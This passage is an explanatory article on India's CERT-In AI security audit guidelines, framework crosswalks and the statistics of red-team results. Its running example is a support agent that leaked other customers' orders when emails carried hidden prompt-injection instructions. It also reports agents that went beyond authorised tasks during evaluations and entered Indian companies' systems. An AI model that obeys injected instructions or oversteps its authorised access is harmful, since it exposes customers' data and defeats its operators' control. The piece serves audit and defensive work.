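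The score measures inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards. A control does not automatically justify a lower tier, so the shop can't move its agent down a tier just by pointing to the email filter. Missing information doesn't justify a low score either. This matters for companies that rent a model, because they often know little about how the supplier trained it or when the supplier last changed it.

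Some features can put a system in a higher tier whatever its combined score. Legal 500 gives two examples:

- privileged access to production environments, the live systems that a business runs on
- no reliable way to stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state

Both triggers matter most for AI agents that act without a person approving each step.

The organisation rates its own systems first, a step that cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee calls the "soft spot" in his opinion piece for The Quint, *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*. Auditors have to validate the rating, and theirs prevails if it is higher. But an outside auditor may never examine a system that its owner rates as low. Bhattacharjee wants CERT-In to publish sample low ratings and examples for each sector, which would at least let a company's own staff notice an implausible score.

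### Scoring the support agent

The following scores for the shop's agent are illustrative, and they describe it as the testers found it, with read access to every customer's orders:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of harm | 2 | A leaked order shows a name, an address and what the customer bought |
| Autonomy | 3 | The agent answers email without anyone approving each reply |
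| Sensitivity of data | 2 | Order records are personal, but contain no medical or bank details |
| Scale of impact | 3 | The agent can read the orders of every customer |
| Exposure | 4 | Anyone can send it an email |
| Reversibility | 3 | The shop can correct a wrong answer but can't take back a leaked order |
| Ability to assess | 3 | The shop rents the model and can't inspect it |

These seven scores add up to 20 out of 28. Whatever the eighth score is, the average of all eight would be between 2.6 and 3.0. The tier depends on the composite bands in section 5 of the guidelines, but an average that close to 3 suggests High.

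A manager who wants a cheaper audit could argue for lower scores because the agent only answers questions (autonomy 2), each leak exposes one customer (scale 2), spam filtering removes some of the mail (exposure 3), and an apology usually settles the matter (reversibility 2). The total then falls to 16 and the average of the seven scores to about 2.3, which looks more like Moderate, though neither scoring comes close to Low. An auditor should reject at least the argument about spam, since a spam filter is a control.

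The red-team record can raise the score but not lower it. Before the test, the shop might have assumed that the agent could see only the orders of the person writing to it, and scored the scale of impact at 1. The 12 leaks show that this assumption was wrong. The clean retest can't lower any score, because it shows that a control works.

The database permission is a harder case. If the shop restricted the agent to the sender's own orders, it could argue that it had changed the system rather than just added a safeguard, so the scale of impact should drop to 1. An auditor might answer that a permission is a control like any other. The shop's argument seems better, since the agent would no longer have access to other customers' orders, but the shop would need to show that nobody could widen the permission without a new assessment.

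Neither of the two known triggers clearly applies. The agent reads a live database, but "privileged access" usually means administrator rights. The shop can switch the agent off, though it can't recall emails already sent. A red team could help settle the second point by provoking the agent and timing how long staff take to stop it.

### What each tier calls for

| Tier | Assurance |
|---|---|
| 1, Low | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
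| 2, Moderate | More formal documentation, and an independent audit at least once a year |
| 3, High | A fuller assessment of risks and impacts, an independent audit and security testing |
| 4, Critical | The most intensive audit, continuous monitoring and yearly red-team exercises |

The independent auditor must come from CERT-In's approved list. According to The Quint, the audit interval for systems rated Moderate or above shortens to six months where the risk warrants it. Small firms may qualify for a simpler assessment of their lower-risk systems. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that they get no relief for systems in the two upper tiers.

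The yearly red-team requirement applies to critical systems, so a shop whose agent is rated High can't cite it as the reason for its test. The extra checks for autonomous systems, which cover prompt injection and misuse of tools, would still apply. The 200 emails are good evidence for the prompt injection check but only indirect evidence for the tool misuse check, because the testers recorded the agent's replies and not its database queries.

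Hindustan Times also reports that an organisation needs a fresh audit within three months if auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion. Whether it reaches two critical problems depends on how the auditor counts. In Dreadnode's test of Llama 4 Scout, the platform rated 232 findings as critical, but an auditor might trace most of them to one weakness in the model's training and record a single problem. The shop's 12 leaks likewise have one cause. If a red team reports each successful attempt as a separate finding, its client could look much worse than a client whose testers group attempts by cause. The auditor should group findings by cause before applying the rule, and should also reassess their severity, because a testing tool's "critical" rating follows the vendor's scale.

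### Nine audit domains

The audit checks fall into nine domains:

1. governance and accountability
2. data lifecycle, quality and privacy
3. model risk management
4. ethics, bias and fairness
5. explainability and transparency
6. security and resilience against attacks
7. continuous monitoring and model drift
8. human oversight
9. third-party and supply-chain assurance

Press accounts differ on whether every system has to cover all nine. *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (Aryan, 2026) reports that all nine apply regardless of risk category, while The Quint reports that low-risk systems have to cover only governance and security. The difference doesn't affect the shop, since its agent is at least Moderate on any reasonable scoring.

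Almost every red-team finding could be labelled "security and resilience", so an auditor would learn little from that label alone. The shop's leak also belongs under data and privacy, and under supply chain because the model is rented. For the supply-chain domain, Legal 500 advises companies to look at the supplier's testing assurances, use of subcontractors and arrangements for changing the model. A supplier's assurance report can count as evidence, but the business still has to understand the risks of its own deployment.

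Other domains need different evidence. For governance, the auditor would look for a named owner for each domain and one executive who answers to the board. For fairness, The Quint's article argues that audits need statisticians and specialists in the relevant field as well as penetration testers. Bhattacharjee accepts that large language models can't fully explain themselves, but thinks behavioural testing and decision logs should be enough for routine uses. He sets a much stricter standard where AI affects a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. On that view, a record of how the agent responds to many different emails could serve as explainability evidence for a shop, but not for a bank's lending system.

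### Who may audit

CERT-In has long kept a list of "empanelled" firms that may carry out security audits. The government counted 237 in March, according to The Quint. High-risk AI audits require competence in AI and more than one person, but CERT-In has not announced how many of the 237 firms qualify. A company with a High-risk system should ask an auditor for examples of AI work, because a listed firm may have experience only with networks and websites.

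These auditors already work under general rules, the Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines (CERT-In, 2025). The guidelines, issued in July 2025, list red-team assessments and audits of AI systems among the work they cover. Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* describes two provisions that matter for AI findings. An auditor's payment may not depend on the outcome of the audit or on the approval of a report that closes the findings. The guidelines also discourage testing that relies on tools alone, which would include running Promptfoo's preset and attaching the report card without further testing.

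CERT-In writes the guidelines and also approves the auditors, much as AIUC does for its own standard. Unlike AIUC, CERT-In doesn't earn money from insuring clients or help them close their gaps.

### Evidence to keep, and for how long

A good red-team record already contains much of the evidence the guidelines require. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that companies must keep training data, model configurations, prompts and later changes traceable so that others can verify them. The audit must also document the system's purpose, boundaries, architecture and risk tier. According to Hindustan Times, systems in production also need an AI bill of materials, a record of the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software that a system relies on. CERT-In had already published technical guidance on such records, and the new guidelines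 make them part of the audit.

If the shop kept such a record, an auditor could quickly check whether the agent the testers attacked is the one now answering customers. The model version, system prompt and list of tools should match.

Companies also have to keep security logs for at least 180 days and synchronise the clocks across all the AI components. The shop could then line up a hostile email, the database query that followed it and the reply. But 180 days is short for a system audited once a year. If the shop deleted its logs after 180 days, an auditor who arrived in December could not see whether the filter was running in April. The shop should keep the filter's logs until the audit is over, and the red-team record for as long as it relies on the result.

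Reportable AI security incidents must reach CERT-In within six hours. A leak of invented orders in a test environment is hardly an incident. It is less clear whether there is an incident to report if the testers obtained a real customer's order, or if the shop searches its old mail because of the finding and discovers that somebody used the same trick. Bhattacharjee notes that an ordinary AI error is not automatically reportable, while a compromised model may be, and he wants CERT-In to publish examples of what is and isn't reportable.

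Companies can only report incidents they notice. In an advisory of 15 October, CERT-In described AI agents that had gone beyond their authorised tasks during evaluations and entered Indian systems. The Indian Express, citing a senior official, reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, an agent researching information from an American company reached the systems of an IT firm in Noida that had once worked for that company. In another, agents found an Indian company's passwords stored in plain text. According to The Quint, the victims learned of the intrusions only because the model providers disclosed them.

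Bhattacharjee concludes that audits should test detection first. A red team could do this with little extra work by recording, for every attack, whether an alert went off and how long a person took to respond. The shop's record includes neither. Its testers know that the filter stopped all 200 emails in the retest, but not whether anyone at the shop would have noticed the attempts.

### How far the guidelines bind anyone

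The AI guidelines use mandatory language throughout, but their legal force is unclear. The 2025 audit rules cite section 70B of India's Information Technology Act and expressly bind approved auditors and the organisations they audit. Legal 500 finds no equivalent statement or effective date in the AI guidelines, and considers it premature to treat every measure as enforceable. Hindustan Times adds that the guidelines don't explain what happens to organisations that ignore them.

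Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* and The Quint's article both report that the guidelines bind CERT-In's approved auditors but not the companies that build AI. An unnamed official told Mint that the guidelines "are for auditors to use" when examining AI systems at large companies that must pass a security audit, and that discussions about a law are separate.

The two readings may have much the same effect on some companies. India's central bank and its securities regulator already require the firms they supervise to hire approved auditors. If those auditors apply the AI guidelines, a bank will have to satisfy the guidelines whether or not they bind it directly. An online shop has no such regulator, so the guidelines would affect it mainly if it chose to be audited or a customer asked for an audit.

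The duties to report incidents within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days are binding, because they come from directions that CERT-In issued in 2022. According to The Quint, replies to information requests in early 2023 showed that only 15 entities had reported incidents on time. The maximum fine for defying CERT-In is 10 million rupees. From May 2027, India's data protection rules will allow penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for security failures, so the leak could cost the shop far more than a missing audit.

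Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation told Mint that non-binding guidelines seldom have much effect on an industry. He may be right about most companies. A tag such as "CERT-In Tier 3, security and resilience" can still be accurate, but a report shouldn't present it as a legal requirement that the shop has met or breached.

### Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The shop is not a frontier developer, so the Illinois audit would apply to its model supplier, if that company is large enough.

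CERT-In gives its auditors nine domains, with checks under each, to audit against. For audits of frontier developers, the obvious candidate for a criterion is the developer's own safety framework, in which the company commits to testing for certain dangers and explains what it will do about them. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

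When a company is audited against its own framework, the meaning of a red-team finding mapped to that framework depends on what the company promised. Suppose that red teams attack two developers' models and obtain dangerous instructions in 3% of attempts at each. The first company promised to keep that rate below 1%, while the second promised "appropriate safeguards" and a test before every release. The result breaches the first company's framework but probably not the second's, even though the first company wrote its framework more carefully. Comparing the two audit reports would require reading both frameworks.

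The mapping also has to be much more exact than an OWASP tag. It must name the document, its date and the relevant commitment, because a company can revise its framework between the test and the audit. Preset tables can't easily supply this, because each developer would need its own table, updated after each revision. Where a commitment is vague, the auditor can confirm that a test took place but has little basis for judging the result.

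Such an audit is still worth having because an independent auditor with access to the complete logs can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them on the model it released, and whether anyone left out attempts that went badly. The arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less, though publication limits this somewhat because customers and competitors can see a weak promise. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lets developers define their own risk tiers, but signatories must justify their choice to the AI Office.

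A register of auditors, such as California's or India's, may simply record who offers audits, or it may work like accreditation and admit only those who have shown they are competent. A customer who receives a report from a registered auditor should check what the auditor had to prove to register, and in particular whether that included any experience of attacking language models.

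## How closely the frameworks match one another

An online shop that has recorded 12 leaks in 200 attempts would like every auditor, customer and regulator to accept that record. Whether they can depends partly on crosswalks, which are tables that link entries in one framework to entries in another. Tools that tag findings automatically rely on similar tables. Many crosswalks show that two entries are related but not how, and only some relationships allow evidence for one entry to count towards the other.

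### Five ways two entries can relate

NIST has a method for describing links between frameworks. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) developed it for cybersecurity and privacy documents in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, but they expect it to work for other subjects. Their example of an unclear mapping is a table that links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's control on account management. The reader can't tell whether the two controls are equivalent, one helps to achieve the other, or they merely overlap.

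One of their remedies borrows five relations from set theory. The examples below come from the AI frameworks:

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | ISO/IEC 42001 and the Indian edition, which adopts the text unchanged |
| Subset | B contains everything in A, and more | ATLAS AML.T0051.001 (hidden instructions) and OWASP LLM01 (prompt injection of any kind) |
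| Superset | A contains everything in B, and more | The same link, read from LLM01 to AML.T0051.001 |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content of its own | MEASURE 2.7 and Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which both concern attacks, though only Article 15 covers accuracy |
| No relationship | A and B share nothing | ATLAS AML.T0051 (prompt injection) and MEASURE 3.3 (complaints from users) |

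The direction of a link matters to an auditor because a company that meets a wide requirement also meets any narrower one inside it, but meeting only the narrower one isn't enough to meet the wide one. For example, the shop's test of hidden instructions covers only part of LLM01.

The mapper also has to record whether the comparison is of wording, meaning or results, a distinction made by Scarfone and colleagues. They compare two NIST entries on managing identities that differ mainly in that one uses "users" and the other "individuals". The entries overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two documents use those words for the same people.

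These relations work best between documents of the same kind, such as two editions of a standard. They fit AI frameworks less well, because an OWASP entry names a risk, a NIST subcategory describes an outcome and an ISO control is a measure. For such pairs, Scarfone and colleagues suggest recording whether one entry supports the other as one possible way of achieving it, a necessary part of it, or something that has to come first. For example, the shop's 200 emails are one possible way of evaluating security under MEASURE 2.7. Setting a risk tolerance under MAP 1.5 has to come before judging the agent against it under MEASURE 2.6.

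### What happens when links form a chain

Few people have a direct crosswalk for every pair of frameworks, so it is tempting to join two or three end to end. If A links to B and B links to C, the logic of sets determines what follows for A and C:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
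| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Subset or intersects | A and C share something |
| Intersects | Subset | A and C share something |
| Subset | Superset or intersects | Nothing |
| Intersects | Superset or intersects | Nothing |

In the last two rows, ATLAS's typed (AML.T0051.000) and hidden (AML.T0051.001) prompt injections are different attacks, but both fall under LLM01. If the shop had tested only typed attacks and labeled the clean result LLM01, a reader could take it as reassurance about incoming email, which nobody had tested.

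Longer chains are worse. Suppose a toolmaker has three crosswalks, each with only defensible links, and uses them to carry the shop's finding from OWASP to the EU AI Act:

| Link | What the two entries share |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2026, prompt injection, to MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | Testing whether hostile input can take control of the system |
| MEASURE 2.7 to ISO/IEC 42001 control A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Documented testing of a system |
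| A.6.2.4 to Article 10 of the EU AI Act, data governance | Test data that represent the intended use |

The shared content changes at each step, from hostile input to testing in general to the data that testers use, so the two ends of the chain have nothing in common. Article 10 is about whether the data for training and testing a high-risk system are relevant, representative and complete. An agent could obey or ignore a hidden instruction whether its training data were good or poor, so neither the 12 leaks nor the clean retest is evidence about Article 10.

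The chain also misses the direct overlap between LLM01 and Article 15, which covers resistance to hostile input. Neither article applies to the shop's agent, which is not a high-risk system, but anyone who compared the two ends of the chain directly would at least find Article 15.

Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about their supporting links. They tell readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions.

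The fourth row of the table of rules covers a safer case, in which the middle entry lies wholly inside both A and C, so A and C must share at least that entry. A crosswalk that connects many frameworks through one central list is therefore more reliable if the entries in that list are narrow.

### Reconciling ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the EU AI Act

Dhiman tried to reconcile these three frameworks in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. He read the official texts, academic articles and practitioner guides, extracted concepts such as roles, controls and kinds of evidence, and compared how each framework treats them. He grouped the results into eight domains, including data governance and human oversight. Most red-team findings belong in the domain for robustness, accuracy and security.

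He finds that all three frameworks treat governance as continuous, centre it on risk management, require documentation, provide for human oversight and address suppliers. He doesn't count how many individual requirements align. Every framework has an entry in each of his eight domains, but this is weak evidence that they match closely, because the domains are so broad that almost any AI rule would fit in one of them.

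Dhiman is more useful on where the frameworks differ. Only the EU AI Act is binding law, so he calls it a "category error" to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with it. They also differ in what they govern (systems in the Act, an organisation's processes in the ISO standard) and in how they define risk. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, NIST expects organisations to assess risk in context, and under the ISO standard each organisation sets its own criteria.

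Dhiman recommends recording all three verdicts instead of merging them, and the shop's agent shows why. The agent is not high-risk under the Act, but its 6% leak rate could still count as serious in a contextual assessment. The ISO verdict depends on the leak rate the shop had decided to tolerate. A single "medium" rating in a crosswalk would not match any of these verdicts.

Dhiman made these judgements alone, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the taxonomy in field studies or experiments. He cites seven guides that he labels practitioner sources, some of them for the mappings themselves. He has published a machine-readable version of the crosswalk, so others can check and correct individual links.

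Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, provide the counts that Dhiman's paper lacks. They built a combined set of controls for AI in transport systems, where cars, roadside equipment and cloud services often belong to different companies. They split the same three frameworks into 154 separate obligations and put pairs of them through three tests:

- **Intent:** do both require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register?
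- **Evidence:** would one record satisfy an assessor for either obligation?
- **Strictness:** does meeting one always mean meeting the other?

The third test also checks whether one framework's requirements are a subset of another's. The EU AI Act lists in detail what a technical file must contain, while ISO/IEC 42001 asks for documented information in general terms. A file that meets the Act's list therefore also meets the ISO clause, but the reverse isn't true. On human oversight, neither text contains the other, so the authors combine the two. Article 10 of the Act lets providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions, and the authors find no counterpart in the ISO standard or the NIST framework.

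The 154 obligations became 12 controls. The authors report that the controls cover 91.7% of the obligations on average, but that figure leaves out obligations they had excluded beforehand:

| Framework | Items before exclusions | Items counted | Items covered | Reported coverage | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | About 45 | 37 | 34 | 91.9% | About 76% |
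| NIST AI RMF | 72 | 62 | 55 | 88.7% | 76% |

The covered items and the last column are calculated from the published percentages and totals. The authors report the exclusions openly and had reasons for them. For example, only an outside body can carry out some EU procedures. But a reader who sees only the 91.7% could assume that it covers each whole framework. That figure also covers none of the duties in Article 55, which requires adversarial testing, because the authors took their EU obligations from Articles 8 to 15 and an annex on documentation.

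The 12 controls are broad, and an obligation counts as covered when it falls under one of them. The control closest to red teaming groups MEASURE 2.6 and 2.7 with the parts of Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity. Of the two subcategories, only MEASURE 2.6 depends on the test results. The shop's record could therefore be good evidence for MEASURE 2.7 and count against MEASURE 2.6, even though both belong to the same control.

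The ISO column has a more basic problem. For this control it cites Annex A.10, which in ISO/IEC 42001 covers relationships with third parties. Elsewhere the catalogue cites entries up to A.18, although Annex A ends at A.10. Butt and colleagues' software followed 141 links in their main scenario and found none broken, because it checks the links against the catalogue's own list, not the standard. They acknowledge that this check does not show whether the mappings match expert judgement. They made the mappings themselves and plan to study how well separate raters agree on a sample.

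### How the Cloud Security Alliance grades its gaps

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 controls. Its entries are much narrower than 12 controls for three frameworks, which makes it a better central list for linking them. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports how far five other frameworks cover those 247 controls:

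| Framework | The Alliance's rating | Full gap | Partial gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, from Germany's information security office | Highest | 3 (1%) | 34 (14%) | 210 (85%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 5 (2%) | 97 (39%) | 145 (59%) |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | High | 104 (42%) | 73 (30%) | 70 (28%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 85 (34%) | 112 (45%) | 50 (20%) |
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | Lower | 110 (45%) | 119 (48%) | 18 (7%) |

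A full gap is a control in the matrix that has no counterpart in the other framework. The table doesn't measure how much of each framework the matrix covers, so a company that put all 247 controls in place could still miss duties under the EU AI Act, and the 34% figure can't be used to work out how many. Companies that already follow one of the five frameworks can use the figures as they stand to see what the matrix would add.

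The ratings don't follow the counts closely. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the EU AI Act but gets a better rating. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern general security, such as physical security and staff matters, which the framework leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 by design. This is a fair reason, but she also notes that NIST's AI guidance leaves infrastructure security to another NIST document, yet NIST gets the lowest rating. NIST has far fewer controls with no gap, which may account for some of the difference.

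The figures for ISO/IEC 42001 may also reflect other standards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, in its 2025 draft, compared the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002". If the current figures still count those two standards, that would explain why so few controls on subjects such as data centres are full gaps. AIUC-1 would have 7 full gaps on the same basis, close to the 5 for ISO/IEC 42001.

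One of those 7 is a control on prompt injection. AIUC-1 requires adversarial tests that include prompt injection (B001) and has a requirement on detecting hostile input (B002), so a rating of "partial gap" would be easy to defend. The Alliance may mean a control that prevents the attack rather than one that tests for or detects it. A shop that read only "full gap" could wrongly conclude that AIUC-1 does not address the attack that exposed its customers' orders.

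The Alliance runs an assurance programme based on its matrix, so it has an interest in showing what the matrix adds. But it publishes the mappings for anyone to check, and it invited public review of the 2025 draft. The three grades are more informative than a bare link, though "partial gap" doesn't specify which part is missing, so a reader has to look that up in the mapping itself.

### A thesis with 30 controls and two human assessors

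Even with a crosswalk, someone still has to judge whether a company's evidence satisfies each control. In her University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) tested whether a language model could make that judgment. She wrote 30 controls based on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and the 2025 OWASP list. The model read a company's documents and scored each control from 0 to 5.

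She invented three companies with low, moderate and high maturity and prepared documents for each. The model scored them 23%, 33% and 71%, in the intended order, so it could tell good documents from bad when she had designed the difference. Real companies' documents are messier, with policies that contradict each other and test reports for systems that no longer exist.

The three companies were each assessed against 30 controls, for 90 assessments in total. Two people checked all of them and agreed on 65 (72.2%). The model's assessments matched the human consensus on 73 (81.1%).

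The second figure doesn't show that the model judged better than a person, even though it looks better than the first, because the consensus already includes both people's opinions. If the consensus took one of the two scores in each of the 25 disputed cases, each assessor would on average match it in about 78 of 90 cases, or 86%, slightly more often than the model did.

Both percentages are also imprecise. Even if the 90 cases were independent, the true rate behind the 81.1% could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. They aren't independent, because the same 30 controls and the same two assessors appear three times, so the real uncertainty is larger. The percentages also don't account for agreement by chance. If the weakest company has almost no documents, most controls will get a 0 or a 1 whoever does the scoring. The figures justify using such a tool for a first draft that a person then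 checks, but not for replacing the person.

The scale limits how a red-team report can affect the score. Verbal claims earn 0 or 1, written policies earn 2 or 3, and technical evidence such as test reports can earn 4 or 5. The scale therefore measures the quality of a company's evidence more than the security of its system. A company with detailed records of many leaks could outscore one that kept no records but whose agent never leaks. Bhaladhare's project partner, Harsh Jannawar, covered adversarial testing in a separate thesis.

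Bhaladhare found no dedicated NIST subcategory for three of the ten OWASP risks: system prompt leakage, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and unbounded consumption. She built a composite control for each by combining two existing entries around a new objective. She regards the missing subcategories as a structural gap in NIST's framework, and the three risks show how little the 2023 text covers particular attacks on language models.

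Whether this is a gap depends on how specific a match has to be. MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience in general, which could include all three risks. Prompt injection also lacks its own subcategory, but it isn't among her three. She also cites NIST's Generative AI Profile as independent support for her finding. The Profile shows that NIST saw a need for extra guidance, but none of its twelve risk categories is dedicated to any of the three risks.

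### When a crosswalk is worth using

The main benefit of a crosswalk is less duplicate work. Butt and colleagues estimate that a company could satisfy the three frameworks with 20 documents instead of 37, although they tested this only on invented deployments. Linking each framework to a central list also saves effort for people who compare frameworks. Eight frameworks need only eight crosswalks this way, instead of the 28 needed to link every pair directly. However, every comparison between two frameworks then relies on a chain of two links, with the problems described above.

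Crosswalks can also give people a shared vocabulary. NIST runs a central catalogue where experts publish links between documents in a standard format that both people and software can read. A security engineer who works with ATLAS techniques and an auditor who works with ISO controls can use these links to find each other's material. Even a poor crosswalk can expose a gap, as the thesis did with its composite controls, because an empty row prompts someone to ask why nothing fits.

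False equivalence is the most serious risk, because a table makes weak links look the same as strong ones. The risk is greatest when the reader wants the frameworks to match. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a crosswalk to the EU AI Act could easily be tempted to skip the legal work, and Dhiman warns that treating the two as equivalent can create liability.

Crosswalks also go out of date whenever either document changes. ATLAS changes monthly and AIUC-1 quarterly, so a table that links the two has to survive about 16 releases a year. Recent examples show how quickly links can fail:

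| Crosswalk or mapping | What changed |
|---|---|
| Bhaladhare's composite controls for LLM07, LLM08 and LLM10 of the 2025 OWASP list | In the 2026 list, the same three risks are LLM08, LLM09 and LLM06 |
| The Alliance's draft mapping to AIUC-1, open for review until December 2025 | It used version 1.0 of the matrix, with 243 controls, and version 1.1 has 247 |
| Butt and colleagues' comparison of the three frameworks | It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, which lawmakers have since postponed |

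The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* states which version of the matrix it used, so readers can at least tell that it is old. Butt and colleagues mention the proposed delay in a footnote. Dhiman deals with drift by keeping the broad domains fixed and updating only the links beneath them, which reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it.

The remaining risk is that many people will rely on a table that reflects one person's judgement. Dreadnode's and Promptfoo's tools both shipped with wrong labels that a check against the official text would have caught. Honest experts also disagree. If two people with the same documents and the same 30 controls differ in 25 of 90 cases, a second person should check one author's links before anyone relies on them. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the reason for each link and having other experts review a sample early to reduce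 individual bias.

The shop could follow this advice with a short entry for each link it intends to rely on. For its AIUC-1 application, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| From | A test for LLM01:2026, prompt injection |
| To | AIUC-1 requirement B001, adversarial robustness, July 2026 release |
| Purpose | To decide whether the March test can count towards B001 |
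| Relation | Subset, judged by results: the test does part of what B001 requires |
| Missing | Jailbreaks, simulated malicious tool calls and quarterly repeats |
| Judged by | The shop's security lead, with the date |
| Checked by | A second person who has read B001, with the date |
| Check again | When OWASP or AIUC publishes a new release |

The "Missing" field is the most useful one for an auditor, but most crosswalks don't have it. Filling it in takes longer than adding a tag, so the shop should write these entries only for requirements that somebody will audit. For the rest, it can give the auditor the record of the 200 emails to compare directly with the requirements.

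## What a red-team result can prove about a requirement

An auditor who compares the record of the shop's 200 emails directly with a requirement still has to decide how much 200 attempts can show. The first test produced 12 leaks, and the retest with the email filter produced none. Neither count gives the agent's true leak rate, but fairly simple arithmetic puts limits on what that rate could be.

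### What 12 in 200 and 0 in 200 support

The observed rate in the first test is 12 / 200, or 6%. Another 200 emails of the same kind might have produced 8 leaks or 17 by chance alone, so a report should give a range as well. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation:

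−1.96 ≤ (0.06 − p) / √(p(1 − p) / 200) ≤ 1.96

Solving for p gives a range from 3.5% to 10.2%. If a requirement allowed a leak rate of up to 5%, this test would not settle whether the agent had breached it, even though the observed rate of 6% is above the limit. The agent would clearly exceed a limit of 2%.

The retest needs a different calculation because it found no leaks. If the true rate is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and 200 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean retest would happen only one time in 20:

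(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

The retest therefore supports a leak rate below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical article about trials that recorded no adverse events.

Much lower rates than 6% could easily have produced the same clean retest:

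| True leak rate | Chance that 200 attempts find no leak |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 1 in 240,000 |
| 1.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 82% |

The record is strong evidence that the filter helped. If the filter had made no difference, the chance of all 12 leaks falling in the first batch would be about 1 in 5,000. The record is weaker evidence of how low the leak rate is now. If the true rate is 0.5% and attackers send 1,000 such emails a year, about five will succeed.

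The 1.5% limit also applies only to emails like the ones the testers sent. It doesn't cover an instruction hidden in an attached spreadsheet, or one in a language the testers didn't try. And if the shop's engineers wrote the filter after reading the 200 test emails, the retest may overstate how well it blocks new ones. Kaur recommends also reporting the success rate of attack families that the developers didn't use during development. Unless there is reason to think that real inputs resemble the test inputs, a clean test places no upper limit on harm in use.

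The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, like separate coin tosses. Suppose the testers wrote 20 differently worded instructions and sent each one ten times. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per wording and ρ measures how strongly attempts with the same wording share an outcome. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the correction is 1.9, so the 200 emails carry about as much information as 200/1.9 ≈ 105 independent ones. In the extreme case, where each wording either always works or never does, the shop has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to 14%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many different wordings the testers used.

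### How many clean attempts a limit needs

The same formula, turned round, shows how large a test has to be before a clean result can support a given limit with 95% confidence:

| Requirement | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Leak rate below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| No leaks ever | No number is enough |

Kaur uses "false certification" to mean the risk that a system with an unacceptable harm rate passes a test with no recorded harm. If the true harm rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 299 prompts is below 5%. For the shop's 200 emails, the chance is 13%, so the shop would need another 99 clean attempts to support a limit of 1% at the 5% threshold. If one attempt caused a leak, the shop would need 473 attempts in total.

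These figures also assume that the shop reports every attempt. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the shop repeats the 200-email test until it gets a clean batch. Each batch has a 13% chance of being clean, so the shop has a 76% chance of getting a clean one within ten batches. An auditor who sees only that batch would draw the wrong conclusion. Kaur proposes that laboratories publish the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they test. The shop would need only a dated plan that fixes the number of emails, along with the complete logs.

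What counts as one attempt can also change the result. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for that share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A customer would want the share of harmful responses, because responses are what users receive. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials.

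### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper limit doesn't show how much a clean test should reassure somebody who is choosing between two views of a system. Kaur's analysis, published in July 2026, uses a likelihood ratio for this. It divides the probability of a clean result if the risk is elevated by the probability of the same result if the risk is acceptable:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

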